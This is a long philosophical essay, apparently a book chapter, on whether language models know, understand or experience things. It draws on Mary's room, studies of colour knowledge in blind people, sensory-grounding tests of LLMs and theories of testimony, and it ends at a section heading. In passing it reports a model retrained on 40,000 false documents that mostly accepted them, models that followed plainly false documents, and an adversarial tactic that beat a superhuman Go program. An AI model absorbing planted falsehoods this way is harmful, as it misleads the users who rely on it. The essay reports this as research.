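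Like the woman with the tide table, most mathematicians now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, because the checkers have confirmed it, but don't understand why. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof would fill about 60,000 pages in ordinary mathematical writing and that Alpöge expects most of it to turn out to be unnecessary. A 76,000-line version followed within days and also passed Rubinstein's checks. Rubinstein has been writing a guide for human readers with help from Claude and two other AI systems. Two days after the announcement, the guide was 265 pages long and still assumed thirteen statements that only the Lean version proves. According to Physics World, the mathematician David Bessis worries that proofs written for a checker may give mathematicians little of the insight they normally hope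 to get from a proof.

Whether Claude itself understands the proof depends partly on what understanding a proof is. An essay in Boston Review mentions two proposals from philosophers. The first is that understanding a proof means having the abilities needed to carry out the reasoning successfully, and there is a strong case that Claude has those. The second is that it means being able to reconstruct the plan behind the proof, but Claude could have produced 17 million lines of correct code with a plan or without one.

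Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, compares the proof to Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought the move was a mistake, but it turned out to be brilliant. Go programs also give a reason for caution, however. In 2023 an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won fourteen of fifteen games against KataGo, a program of superhuman strength, by slowly encircling a group of its stones, a tactic that a human player would have noticed. The system that found the proof could have a similar weakness. Checking the proof again wouldn't reveal it, because a weakness in the system doesn't make a checked proof wrong.

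The kind of oral examination Turing had in mind might reveal such a gap. The Riemann hypothesis is a claim about where the zeta function equals zero. Since 1936 mathematicians have known of another function with a very similar symmetry for which the matching claim is false, so the proof must fail when applied to that function. An examiner could ask Claude which step fails and why. Because the proof is new, Claude couldn't have learned the answer from a textbook.

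The proof also does not affect the octopus argument. People cannot see numbers any more than machines can, so a model's success in number theory is little evidence about whether it knows what it is talking about when it mentions a coconut.

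## What only experience teaches: love and the Sistine Chapel

Someone who has never left Nebraska can know that coconuts float, explain why they do, and work out what a castaway could make from one. If she has never eaten coconut, though, she doesn't know how it tastes. The complaint about chatbots is hardest to answer when it concentrates on this kind of ignorance. It can then grant a chatbot every fact about the Sistine Chapel and as good an understanding of Renaissance painting as any scholar has, and still argue as follows:

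1. Nobody knows what it is like to stand under the ceiling, or to love someone, without having had that experience or a very similar one.
2. A language model has had no such experience.
3. Therefore, a language model doesn't know what these things are like, however well it describes them.

Better answers from a model wouldn't refute this argument, because it already allows for perfect answers. The first premise is about the limits of description, and philosophers have disagreed about it for over a century. The second seems obvious, but a model could lack the experience in two very different ways. It might never have received any signal from the chapel, or it might be incapable of having any experiences.

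### Acquaintance and description

Bertrand Russell gave the debate its vocabulary. In a paper of 1911 he wrote that we know a thing by acquaintance when we are directly aware of it, and by description when we know only that exactly one thing fits some phrase. Nobody alive has met Michelangelo, but anyone can understand "The painter of the Sistine ceiling was a sculptor". On Russell's analysis, the sentence says that exactly one thing painted the ceiling and that it was a sculptor:

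∃x (Px ∧ ∀y (Py → y = x) ∧ Sx)

Here P means "painted the Sistine ceiling" and S means "was a sculptor". The formula contains no name for Michelangelo, so a person can grasp it without being acquainted with him.

Russell used "acquaintance" much more narrowly than people do in everyday speech. He thought that people are acquainted with their own sensations and memories and with general qualities such as redness, but never with physical objects. A tourist in the chapel is acquainted with patches of colour and a smell, and knows the building only by description, as whatever causes them. On this view, the tourist's only advantage over someone who has only read about the chapel is acquaintance with those sensations.

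He also held that we can understand a sentence only if we are acquainted with everything it is ultimately about. One description can rest on another, but the chain has to end in acquaintance. If he was right, a system acquainted with nothing can't understand even the sentence about the sculptor, and the complaint applies to the name of the chapel's painter as well as to the chapel's smell. Many philosophers now think this principle is too strong, partly because of Kripke's theory of names. If we drop the principle, it seems possible to know every truth about a thing without being acquainted with it.

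### What Mary learns

In 1982, Frank Jackson described someone in roughly that position. Mary is a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, learning from black-and-white books and television. She knows every physical fact about colour, including how each wavelength of light affects the eye and what happens in the brain when someone calls a tomato red. One day she leaves the room and sees a tomato. Jackson thought it obvious that she then learns what it is like to see red. Since she already knew all the physical facts, he concluded that some facts are not physical.

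Jackson later gave up that conclusion, but many philosophers still agree that Mary gains something. If she gains a new fact, as he first thought, there are facts about red, and presumably about love and incense, that no text can convey to someone who lacks the experience. A language model would be missing those facts no matter how much text it was trained on.

Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis replied that Mary gains new abilities but learns no new facts. She can now recognise red at sight, imagine it and remember it. Words couldn't have given her these abilities, but they can't teach anyone to ride a bicycle either, and nobody infers that there are non-physical facts about bicycles. This view suggests that we could find out whether a machine knows what red is like by testing its abilities, though telling colours apart doesn't seem to be enough. A colour-matching machine in a paint shop can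 distinguish shades of red more finely than Mary ever will, but it would be strange to say that it knows what red is like. Lewis meant the abilities to recognise and imagine *experiences*, which excludes the paint machine but also means that we can't apply his test to a chatbot without first deciding whether it has experiences.

Earl Conee objected that a person can have the ability without the knowledge. He imagined Martha, who is very good at picturing a shade halfway between two she has seen. She has never seen cherry red, but she knows it lies midway between two familiar shades. She is able to imagine it, but until she does, she doesn't know what it is like to see it. A person can also have the knowledge without the ability. Someone who can't form mental images still knows what red is like while she is looking at a tomato.

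Conee thinks Mary gains acquaintance. Before her release she knew the quality only through descriptions, such as "the quality people experience when they look at ripe tomatoes". Now she knows the quality itself, much as someone who has read everything about Rome comes to know the city by going there. On this account, a language model could know every truth about the smell of the chapel (*savoir*) and still not know the smell (*connaître*). This fits the way people talk about travel and food better than the other accounts do, but that is only weak evidence that it's true.

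Daniel Dennett denies that Mary learns anything. He thinks that if her captors tried to trick her by showing her a bright blue banana as her first coloured object, she would notice at once, because someone who knew *every* physical fact would know exactly how her own nervous system reacts to blue things and to yellow ones. If he is right, a complete enough description gives a person what experience gives, and the first premise is false. This does little to show that existing language models have such knowledge, because they learn from what people happened to write down, which is nowhere near every physical fact about colour vision.

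### Judging a ceiling from reports

As well as having sensations in the chapel, many visitors conclude that the ceiling is magnificent. Richard Wollheim argued in the second edition of *Art and Its Objects* (1980) that a judgment of aesthetic value like this one has to rest on first-hand experience of the object. According to his acquaintance principle, people can't pass such judgments on to each other except within very narrow limits.

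Ordinary speech supports him. People can naturally say "The chapel is about forty metres long, though I've never seen it", but "The ceiling is magnificent, though I've never seen it" sounds wrong, and most people would add "apparently".

But people seem to learn about beauty from others all the time. The statue of Zeus at Olympia was lost in antiquity, yet ancient accounts still make it reasonable to believe that it was magnificent. Tourists plan holidays around other people's verdicts, which would be foolish if they couldn't learn from them what is worth seeing. Most admirers of the Sistine ceiling have only seen photographs. Defenders of Wollheim's principle must either dismiss these admirers' judgments or accept that seeing a photograph is close enough to first-hand experience. If they accept that, they need to explain why reading a very detailed description isn't close enough too.

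There are also other explanations for why the remark sounds odd. Someone who calls a soup delicious implies that they have tasted it, and someone who calls a ceiling magnificent may likewise imply that they have seen it. The speaker would then be misleading people about whether they have seen the ceiling, rather than claiming knowledge they can't have. Robert Hopkins suggests that other people's reports can make knowledge of beauty available to us, but that a norm forbids us from relying on those reports instead of looking for ourselves.

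Wollheim's principle is probably false as a claim about knowing *that* something is beautiful. A weaker claim, that fully appreciating its beauty requires experiencing it, is much more plausible. Part of appreciating the ceiling is seeing how the painted stonework seems to carry the real vault, and nobody can see that without looking. A person born blind can know that the ceiling is magnificent, and so can a language model, if it knows anything, but neither admires it the way a visitor does.

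### Love as a feeling and as a practice

L.A. Paul, who credits language models with instrumental knowledge, is better known for her book *Transformative Experience* (2014). She calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches people something they couldn't have learned without it, as a first taste of durian does, and personally transformative if it changes what they care about most. Becoming a parent is usually both, and falling in love very often is too.

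Paul's main concern is how anyone can choose such an experience rationally. The standard way to evaluate an option A is to multiply the value V of each possible outcome by its probability, and add up the results:

EV(A) = Σᵢ P(oᵢ | A) · V(oᵢ)

A woman deciding whether to have a child can estimate the probabilities from other people's lives. But if V depends on what loving that child will be like for her, she can't fill it in, because she doesn't yet know what that is like and having the child may change what she values. Her friends can't fill it in for her either, however well they describe loving their own children.

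Critics reply that people estimate such values by comparison. The woman has loved her parents, some friends and perhaps a dog, and she can learn from surveys how satisfied parents like her tend to be. Paul can accept that the surveys make having a child a sensible bet, but denies that they let the woman imagine what being a parent would be like for her.

A person who has never been in love can compare it to other feelings. When they read love poetry, they can draw on homesickness, jealousy or grief for a grandmother. Even Mary, the scientist in Frank Jackson's thought experiment who has never seen colour, has seen black, white and grey. If a language model has never had any experience, then unlike them it has nothing to compare love or colour with.

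All of this treats love as a feeling, which Wittgenstein thought was a mistake. He pointed out that we put love to the test but not pain. People often say that love can't have been real because it went away so quickly, but nobody says that about pain.

A man who loves his wife sits with her through two months in hospital, learns which nurse she trusts, turns down a job in another city and notices when she would rather not talk. An observer can see most of this. A nurse who has watched hundreds of couples on the ward knows that he loves his wife, and knows a great deal about how people love well and badly, even if she has never been in love herself. Friends sometimes realise that two people are in love before they do.

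A chatbot trained on letters, novels, memoirs and divorce cases has taken in descriptions of far more of this conduct than any nurse has witnessed. If she can know love as a practice without having had the feeling, then never having had it can't disqualify the chatbot. A better objection is that practising love means giving up things like sleep, money or a job in another city, and a chatbot has none of these to lose. Much of what the husband knows is also about one woman, such as how she laughs when embarrassed. That isn't in any book, although he could write it down for the chatbot to read.

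### What people born blind know about colour

Experiments can partly answer how much a person can learn about an experience from other people's words. Colour is a good place to start because only sight gives direct access to it, and some people have never seen it. John Locke supposed that a blind person could learn to say that marigolds are yellow and still think that yellow was a texture. Early educational psychologists called blind people's words for colour and light "verbalisms" because they thought the words meant nothing to the people using them.

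Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman showed in 1985 that this was wrong by studying blind children, including a four-year-old named Kelli. Bedny and colleagues (2019) recount that when someone asked Kelli to stop her mother from seeing an object, Kelli hid it in her pocket. She also understood that colours are properties of physical things, and that sighted people could perceive them but she could not.

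Marina Bedny's group at Johns Hopkins University has since tested adults. Its 2021 study, which Emma Barratt summarised for the British Psychological Society, asked 20 people born blind and 19 sighted people how likely two things of the same kind were to have the same colour. Both groups thought that two bananas would probably match, two cars might well not, and two stop signs would, because a stop sign's colour helps it do its job. They also agreed about invented objects, which nobody could have described to them before. In the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021), Bedny concludes that conversation conveys a deep understanding of colour better than it conveys arbitrary colour facts.

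An earlier experiment shows how badly language can convey the arbitrary facts. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, gave blind and sighted adults cards with the names of 30 animals and asked them to sort the cards by shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups' sortings correlated at 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, where 1 would be perfect agreement, but only at 0.35 for colour. Sighted people put the polar bear with the sheep and the swan, and the pig with the flamingo, while blind people formed no such groups.

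Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly work out what an animal looks like from other things they know, rather than by remembering what sighted people tell them. Blind participants did worst on colour, which should have been the easiest to learn from sighted people, who described colours far more consistently than shapes or textures. Someone who knows that robins and flamingos are birds can infer that they have feathers and wings, but not that flamingos are pink.

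Blind people may know a fact about colour but not use it. Studies reviewed in *Entropy in Semantic Memory Navigation in Blind and Sighted Individuals* (2026) found that colour affected sighted people's judgements of how similar fruits and vegetables are, but not blind people's. Kim and colleagues note that this was true even of blind people who correctly said that bananas are yellow.

In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people born blind, 59 sighted people and a text-only version of GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 objects was likely to have. Bright colours serve a purpose on half of the objects, such as a book of fairy tales, and are irrelevant or distracting on the rest, such as an instruction manual. The blind participants, the sighted participants and GPT-4 all gave the first kind of object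 more colours, by about the same margin.

Individual sighted people's estimates correlated at 0.72, on average, with those of a separate group of 40 sighted people. The figure for blind people was 0.59. GPT-4's estimates correlated at 0.50 with those of individual people, whether blind or sighted. The researchers also compared estimates within matched pairs of objects, such as how many more colours the storybook got than the manual. On this measure GPT-4 agreed with the blind participants (0.60) but not reliably with the sighted ones (0.23). This result is suggestive, but it comes from thirty pairs and one model from 2023.

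One blind participant explained that a manual would need a single colour so that people could find it among other booklets. GPT-4 began its explanation with "Most I've seen", which can't be literally true of a model that had only received text. On plain colour facts, however, GPT-4 did better than blind people. It gave "brown" for aardvarks and "pink" for axolotls, whereas in one of the studies that Hauptman and colleagues cite, only half of the blind participants called bananas yellow. A model trained on trillions of words has had many more chances to learn such facts than a person who relies on conversation.

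Words also carry some stranger associations. Sighted people tend to think that red is heavier than yellow, and Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* that people blind from early in life think so too, though less strongly. In *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness*, colour-blind men matched colours with emotions much as other people did. The two groups' answers correlated at 0.82 for colour words and 0.80 for coloured patches.

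The people born blind in these studies are in a position similar to Mary's, though they know much less science. They reason well about colour, which is strong evidence against Locke. But none of them has learned from all this conversation what red looks like, and the experiments give no reason to think that more conversation would help.

### How much of the senses gets into text

Text-only models also pick up how sensations relate to each other. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared the distances between a model's internal vectors for colour words with the distances between the colours as people perceive them, and found a partial match. In 2024 Raja Marjieh and colleagues had GPT models rate the similarity of pairs of sensations of six kinds, including colours, musical pitches and tastes. They reconstructed the colour wheel from the colour ratings. Models could learn these relations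 from text because people write "reddish orange" but hardly ever "reddish green", and describe the same sunset as red or as orange. *Consensus Paper* points out that many people born blind also know that colours form a circle.

A colour wheel gives only the relations between colours, though. If someone saw every colour turned a third of the way round the wheel, tomatoes would look to him the way grass looks to other people. He would still say that red is closer to orange than to green, and everything he wrote about colour could match what everyone else writes. Mary could know the wheel perfectly and still have to guess the colour of the first unlabelled red card she saw. The real space of colours is slightly lopsided, so a clever Mary might be able to deduce which card was which, whereas other people can tell by looking.

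Qiu (2025) and co-authors found that concepts inside language models predicted people's judgments and resembled patterns of activity in human brains, and they conclude that human-like concepts can arise from predicting language alone. The most detailed evidence on the limits of learning from text comes from Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They used existing ratings of about 4,442 English words, made by thousands of people on several scales. Seven scales had no direct connection to a particular sense, such as how pleasant or how exciting a thing is. Six measured how much people experience the thing through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell or sensations inside the body. Another five measured how much they experience it by using a part of the body, such as the hands or feet.

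The researchers gave the same task to versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini from around 2023. The models' ratings agreed well with people's on the general scales. For example, GPT-4's ratings of pleasantness correlated at 0.93 with people's average ratings. All four models agreed less well with people on the scales for the senses and the body.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether each model agreed with individual people as closely as those people agreed with each other. GPT-4 didn't fall detectably short on any of the seven general scales, but it did on two of the six sensory scales and three of the five bodily ones. The other three models fell short on every sensory and bodily scale. The gap for smell was 4.85 standard deviations for PaLM, 4.22 for Gemini and 2.26 for GPT-3.5, but only 0.30 for GPT-4. None of the four models could smell, so GPT-4's smaller gap didn't come from experience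 of smell.

The researchers first asked the models how much *they* experienced each thing through the senses, the same question they had asked the human volunteers. When the models kept answering that they had no body, the researchers asked how much *human beings* experience it instead. The study therefore tested whether models know certain facts about people, and even a perfect score wouldn't have shown that a model had ever smelled a rose. The low scores show that models of that period had missed some of these facts, perhaps because people seldom write about which muscles they use.

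Later models still seem to have a gap, but a different one. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) tested 21 models, including leading commercial ones. The models rated how closely an abstract idea is tied to the senses or to bodily feelings much as people do, but when asked to list whatever the idea brought to mind, they drew on the senses and the body differently. They were a bit like the blind participants who knew that bananas are yellow but didn't use the fact when comparing fruit.

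### What images add

Xu and colleagues tested whether learning from images helped by comparing GPT-4 and Gemini, which were trained on images and text, with GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which were trained on text alone. They used the human ratings to calculate how closely each of the 18 scales was associated with vision. This association explained about 70% of the variation across scales in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and about 26% for Gemini over PaLM. The benefit seemed to extend beyond sight, for instance to touch, perhaps because pictures can show something about how things feel, as a picture of a cactus does.

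The comparison can't show that pictures caused the improvement, because GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, and the companies had published little about either. The researchers also report that DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as GPT-4. DeepSeek-V3 learned from text, so a model can reach that level without images. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025) found that models trained on images did no better than comparable text-only models on a task about sensory contrasts. The best score, 72%, came from BERT, a text-only model from 2018.

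Sometimes, however, seeing makes a large difference. *Telling Is Not Seeing* (2026) used a standard eye test in which people arrange 15 coloured caps in order of hue. Colour-blind people make mistakes that reveal which type of colour blindness they have. The researchers told recent models that they were colour-blind, named the type, and said which kind of light-sensitive cell was missing from the eye. They then gave the models 20 arrangements of the caps for each of three types. For red-blindness, two of the scores were only 2 and 7 out of 20, because the models usually produced the order typical of green-blindness. When the researchers instead left out the description and altered the colours to look as they do to each type of viewer, the models got 54 to 59 out of 60 right.

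A person with normal vision might do no better from the description. But the experiment shows that a model can have the relevant facts in words, fail to apply them to a particular row of caps, and succeed once it receives the right input. The successful models received the colours that a colour-blind viewer sees and put them in order, which does not show that they knew what it is like to be colour-blind.

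### Missing input and missing experience

A digital camera in the Sistine Chapel receives a lot of information about colour, but hardly anybody thinks that it experiences anything. A person born blind receives none of that information but has as rich a conscious life as anyone else. People who say that a chatbot has never "really" seen the ceiling could mean that it lacks visual information, which the camera has, or conscious experience, which the blind person has.

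More input can make up for a lack of information. Chatbots already accept photographs and sound. Nobody has given them smells in the same way, but a chemist could take air samples in hundreds of churches, and a developer could train a model on the measurements and visitors' descriptions. Such a model might recognise the Sistine Chapel from a jar of its air. It could probably describe the smell better than most visitors, who would struggle to put it into words. Trott notes in *Language models and the ineffable* that English speakers are much less consistent in naming smells than in naming colours. The Jahai, a hunter-gatherer people, name smells as consistently as they name what they see, so part of the difficulty lies in English.

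Whether the model with the air samples would *smell* anything depends on whether it is conscious, meaning whether there is anything it is like to be that model. Some philosophers think the right organisation is enough for consciousness, whatever a system is made of, but they disagree about whether language models have that organisation. Others think consciousness requires a living body or something very like a brain. If a model isn't conscious, adding sensors wouldn't give it experiences, just as a better lens doesn't give a camera experiences.

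Even if a model is conscious, the second premise still holds if the model was trained only on text. Processing a description of incense might feel like something to the model, but that needn't be anything like smelling incense. The model would not know what incense smells like, just as Mary did not know what red looks like until she left her room. Sensors might let it find out. Even then, its experience of the chapel's air might be nothing like a human visitor's, just as a dog's experience probably isn't like a human's.

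It is hard to see how talking to the model could settle this. Trott observes that a researcher can test a text-only model only with words. If words can express what the researcher is looking for, the model could have learned the right response from words, and if they can't, the researcher has no way to ask about it. His example is physical pain, which the critic Elaine Scarry thought resists language altogether. The McGill Pain Questionnaire partly gets round this by asking patients to choose from groups of words. One group includes "throbbing", "pulsing" and "beating", which all describe pain that comes and goes in a rhythm, and the patient's choices help doctors find the cause. A language model can learn which of these words go together and which illnesses they indicate, which may make it very useful to a patient. But people have written about throbbing headaches so often that a model would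 learn to use the word correctly whether or not it had ever felt anything.

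## What is passed on when a model repeats what people say

A neurologist who has never had a migraine learns from her patients how one feels, and learns most of the rest of what she knows about migraines from textbooks and colleagues. Nobody would call her ignorant about them. Philosophers call it testimony when someone tells others something so that they can learn it on the speaker's word, and most of what anyone knows about history, medicine or distant places comes from testimony. So being second-hand doesn't by itself stop a language model's facts from being knowledge. If the neurologist knows what she reports and the model doesn't, she must do something with the reports she receives that the model doesn't do.

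### What a hearer adds

Michelangelo stood on a platform and bent his head back to paint the Sistine ceiling, though many people believe he lay on his back. Suppose a guide tells this to a tourist who has always heard the other story. She can consider whether the guide is likely to know. She can connect what he says with other things she knows, such as that Michelangelo once sketched himself at work on the ceiling, standing with one arm raised. If she repeats it and a friend objects, the friend will expect her to defend it or take it back.

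Philosophers disagree about how carefully a hearer has to weigh the source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two main camps. Reductionists think that a hearer needs positive reasons to consider the speaker reliable, and that these reasons can't ultimately come from testimony. A model trained only on text has nothing but testimony, so by this standard it could never have the reasons it needs, however many reports it compared. But the rule also seems to exclude three-year-olds, who haven't been able to check much of what their parents tell them. Adults would have trouble meeting it too, since few have confirmed any history for themselves.

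Non-reductionists think that people may believe what they hear unless they have a reason to doubt it. Their opponents imagine a notebook, dropped by aliens and apparently written in English, which reports that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. A reader has no reason to doubt this, but it would be silly to believe it. Some non-reductionists therefore add that a hearer must stay alert for signs of falsehood. Models don't always do this well. The model that Slocum and colleagues retrained on 40,000 false documents about baking mostly went along with them, although its earlier training must have included many ordinary cake recipes. A baker would have objected by the second document, but might also have given in after reading them all.

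Neither theory gives a reason to think that only people can learn from testimony. The clearest difference between a model and the tourist at dinner is that she has to answer for what she repeats.

### Libraries that write new sentences

The psychologist Alison Gopnik and her co-authors regard language models as a cultural technology, like the library or the printing press, which lets people pass on what they have found out. They think it is a mistake to look for a hearer at all, just as it would be a mistake to ask whether a library believes its books. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) call this view "bibliotechnism", defend it against one objection, and then raise a harder one.

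The first objection is that a library holds only sentences that somebody wrote, while a language model produces new ones, and it is unclear how a new sentence can mean anything if nobody meant anything by it. Lederman and Mahowald answer by considering a series of simpler machines. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the name refers to the poet. The name in every printed copy also refers to him, because a chain of causes connects each copy to what the biographer wrote. The same is true of a copy made when a page accidentally falls into a faulty photocopier. Lederman and Mahowald call this derivative meaning.

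If a program picks single words at random from human writing, each word keeps its borrowed meaning. But if the program happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they think the string as a whole means nothing, like a sentence the wind has blown into sand. Another program takes a human sentence and swaps the names, producing "Barack Obama was born in 1564". That sentence is false, and perhaps nobody had thought it before, but it is meaningful because the program reliably keeps the original sentence's structure.

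A language model must preserve more than grammar, since a sentence like "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but meaningless. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that models also preserve intelligibility. A model trained on intelligible text writes intelligible text, but it would write gibberish if it had been trained on gibberish. A chatbot's new sentence about the Sistine Chapel can therefore be meaningful and true even if the chatbot has no thoughts about it.

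Lederman and Mahowald's harder objection concerns names that a model makes up. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for them and state true facts about them. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who belonged to the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. Presumably nobody had called him that before, so the name can't have inherited its reference from earlier writing. Lederman and Mahowald also imagine a model that draws a new picture with keyboard characters, names its parts and uses those names to describe it. They expected models to manage this but left the testing to others. The coding agents of late 2026 routinely do something similar when they write a function, name it and then discuss it.

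A bibliotechnist could still trace the new name's reference to some human being's intentions. The people who rated the model's answers in post-training are one possibility, but a base model that nobody had rated could probably do the task too. The developers are another, but the model would write the same text if they had built it only to measure how probable sentences are. Perhaps the user intends the name to refer to whoever fits the description. But a program that generates random prompts might produce this request by chance, and the answer would look just as meaningful. Lederman and Mahowald think the reader is the most promising candidate. But a reader can also understand words in the sand, so a bibliotechnist would have to explain why those mean nothing.

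It is simpler to say that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. According to interpretationism, a view associated with Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if supposing that it has them explains its behaviour well. So anyone who takes interpretationism at all seriously should count the invented names as some evidence that models have beliefs. The strength of that evidence depends on what else could explain the names. The network evidently connects the new name with what it has stored about Robespierre, and that connection might explain its later answers about Marion Starlight without appeal to intentions.

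### Learning from someone who doesn't believe it

People can learn from a library even though it knows nothing, so they might also learn from a chatbot that knows nothing. On one popular theory of testimony, though, they can't come to know something just by taking the chatbot's word for it, because the speaker must know it too.

Its defenders compare testimony with memory. I can't know something today by remembering it if I never knew it before, and in the same way you can't give me knowledge you don't have. If they are right and models know nothing, nobody can learn who painted the ceiling by taking a chatbot's word for it.

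*On Testimony and Transmission*, by Carter and Nickel, quotes in full the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's best-known counterexample, which is about a teacher called Stella. Stella is a creationist whose belief rests on faith. She accepts that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against her, and she thinks she has a duty to teach what the evidence supports. She consults good sources, prepares careful notes and tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The children believe her. It seems that they now know this, although Stella doesn't, because she doesn't believe it.

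Carter and Nickel contrast Stella with Ian, an eight-year-old whose father has lost his voice. Ian phones the internet provider and repeats its instructions for fixing the router without understanding them. Defenders of the theory can say that Ian is only relaying a message, as an answering machine would, and that his father learns from the call centre. Stella's case is much harder to dismiss, because she explains the claim and endorses it in class. A chatbot resembles Ian when it reads out a web page it has just found, but is more like Stella when it rephrases an explanation and applies it to the user's case.

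Paul Faulkner replies that somebody in the chain must know, even if the last speaker doesn't. The information in Stella's textbooks comes from biologists who knew about *Homo erectus*. Most of what chatbots get right would meet this weaker requirement too, since historians, for example, know who painted the ceiling.

Carter and Nickel answer with an example in which nobody who passes on a claim knows it to be true. A devout physicist observes a particle whose existence contradicts his religion. Two equally devout physicists repeat the experiment and recommend his paper for publication, and a teacher, Stella, teaches the result. None of the four believes the particle exists, but Stella's pupils seem to learn that it does. Tyler Burge thinks the chain as a whole has the knowledge in such cases. Carter and Nickel suspect he says this only to save the theory, because nobody insists that a scientific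 instrument knows what its display shows.

Lackey concludes that learning from a speaker depends on whether the speaker's statements are reliable, not on whether the speaker believes them. This seems right, so a user can learn who painted the ceiling from a chatbot even if the chatbot doesn't know. The usefulness of chatbots is therefore poor evidence that they know things.

Robert Audi worries that if Stella would teach whatever her school required, true or false, then pupils who rely on her word alone are just lucky to be at a good school. This worry applies even more to chatbots, which often repeat what somebody has given them. When Afendulev and colleagues told models to rely on relevant documents, the models did so even when a document was plainly false. A company that runs a chatbot can add text that the user never sees, so the user may be relying on the company's honesty as well as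 on the model.

The hearer can also be at fault. Lackey imagines Quinn, who is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he would believe anything Kevin told him. Kevin truthfully tells him that he is moving to Brooklyn. Quinn believes this but doesn't know it, because he would have believed it even if he had excellent evidence that Kevin was lying. Similarly, someone who accepts whatever a chatbot writes doesn't know that its answer is right, even when it is.

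### Thermometers and witnesses

The philosopher Edward Craig distinguished informants, who tell us things, from indicators, which we can learn things from by observing them. A thermometer is an indicator, because a person who reads it learns the temperature without taking anyone's word for it. A man is also an indicator when we see from his wet coat that it is raining, and he becomes an informant when he tells us so.

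Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller doubt that it matters whether a person or a computer speaks. An airport employee who announces a gate change over the loudspeaker asserts something. If a computer plays the same announcement, the announcement serves the same purpose and passengers learn from it for the same reason, so Freiman and Miller ask why it isn't an assertion too.

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, replies that the computer can't cooperate. The argument builds on Paul Grice, who thought of conversation as a joint activity in which each person tries to contribute what the other needs. Suppose I ask a lost-looking stranger at a station whether she needs help, and when she starts to explain, I say that I was only curious and wish her luck. I have broken something like a contract. Almotahari uses the term "discursive respect" for the attitude I lacked,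 which is a disposition to give the other person's aims in the conversation their proper weight and to act accordingly. The argument then runs:

1. A cooperative speaker must have discursive respect.
2. Present-day language models can't have it.
3. So they can't be cooperative speakers.
4. Making an assertion requires the ability to pass on knowledge as people do when all goes well, by giving their word.
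5. That ability requires the ability to cooperate.
6. Therefore, present-day language models can't make assertions.

Almotahari defends the second premise indirectly. People who work together owe each other respect, so if a chatbot had discursive respect for its users, they would owe it some in return. But someone who closes the browser tab while a chatbot is still answering owes it no apology. Almotahari suggests that this is probably because nothing can make a chatbot feel small.

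The argument depends heavily on the judgment about the browser tab, which people who think chatbots might have feelings may not share. Almotahari also allows that an adult can show discursive respect to a small child without the child owing any back, because the adult does most of the work in the conversation. Perhaps chatbots stand to their users as adults do to children. Almotahari could answer that users, unlike small children, are able to let someone finish a sentence.

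Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that people can't learn from models. Almotahari accepts that a reliable model may pass on knowledge, perhaps much as an animal does by signalling. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry discusses a case of Lackey's that suggests users might gain very little extra knowledge if the model could also give its word. In this case, your friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and a stranger called Evelyn overhears. Your friend has given her word to you and not to Evelyn, but Evelyn's belief seems just as well supported as yours. If the shop turns out to be shut, though, only you can complain to your friend.

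*LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), by the blogger TsviBT, argues that people who assert something should stake some of their reputation on it, so that others can learn whom to trust about what. Others should also be able to question them and trace their claims back to the source. In one example, David decides that the group should shun Alice because Carol says she is a liar and Bob says she is a cheat. But Carol and Bob are both relying on Eve, so David has only one witness. A model trained on what Carol and Bob wrote might report that Alice is widely considered dishonest, leaving David with no names to follow up. The story about Michelangelo lying on his back has probably spread in much the same way, through thousands of pages that copied one another.

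Some of this complaint is out of date. A chatbot can now answer follow-up questions and often link to its sources, and people do keep track of which models get things right. But another point in the essay would hold even if models had minds. Someone who posts a chatbot's text as their own invites readers to trust a person who may not have checked it. Anyone who hasn't checked the text has skipped the work the tourist does when she weighs what the guide told her.

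Researchers at Google, which makes language models, are more hopeful. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, leave aside whether models have justified beliefs. They define an epistemic AI agent as a system that can pursue aims such as finding things out without sustained human input, and that shapes the information people rely on. They expect such agents to work as scientists, journalists and archivists, among other roles. People already have to trust experts because nobody can master every subject. Marchal and colleagues think it would be reasonable to trust these agents too if they were demonstrably competent, made claims that were open to refutation, and behaved as an intellectually honest person would. They also want technical systems that record where information came from.

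Such records would help David find out about Eve, and they are becoming more necessary because a model may now be repeating what another model wrote. Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of recent US news articles.

Engineers can't easily give an agent a reputation that it would mind losing. A thermometer has nothing to lose either, but people rightly trust it because its manufacturer can test it at every temperature it will have to measure. Nobody can test a witness that way, which is one reason courts cross-examine witnesses and punish perjury. No test can cover everything a chatbot will say, because it answers questions on any subject and is far more reliable on some than on others. As far as anyone can tell, the threat of punishment that helps keep a witness honest also means nothing to it.

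### "Visitors say it is overwhelming"

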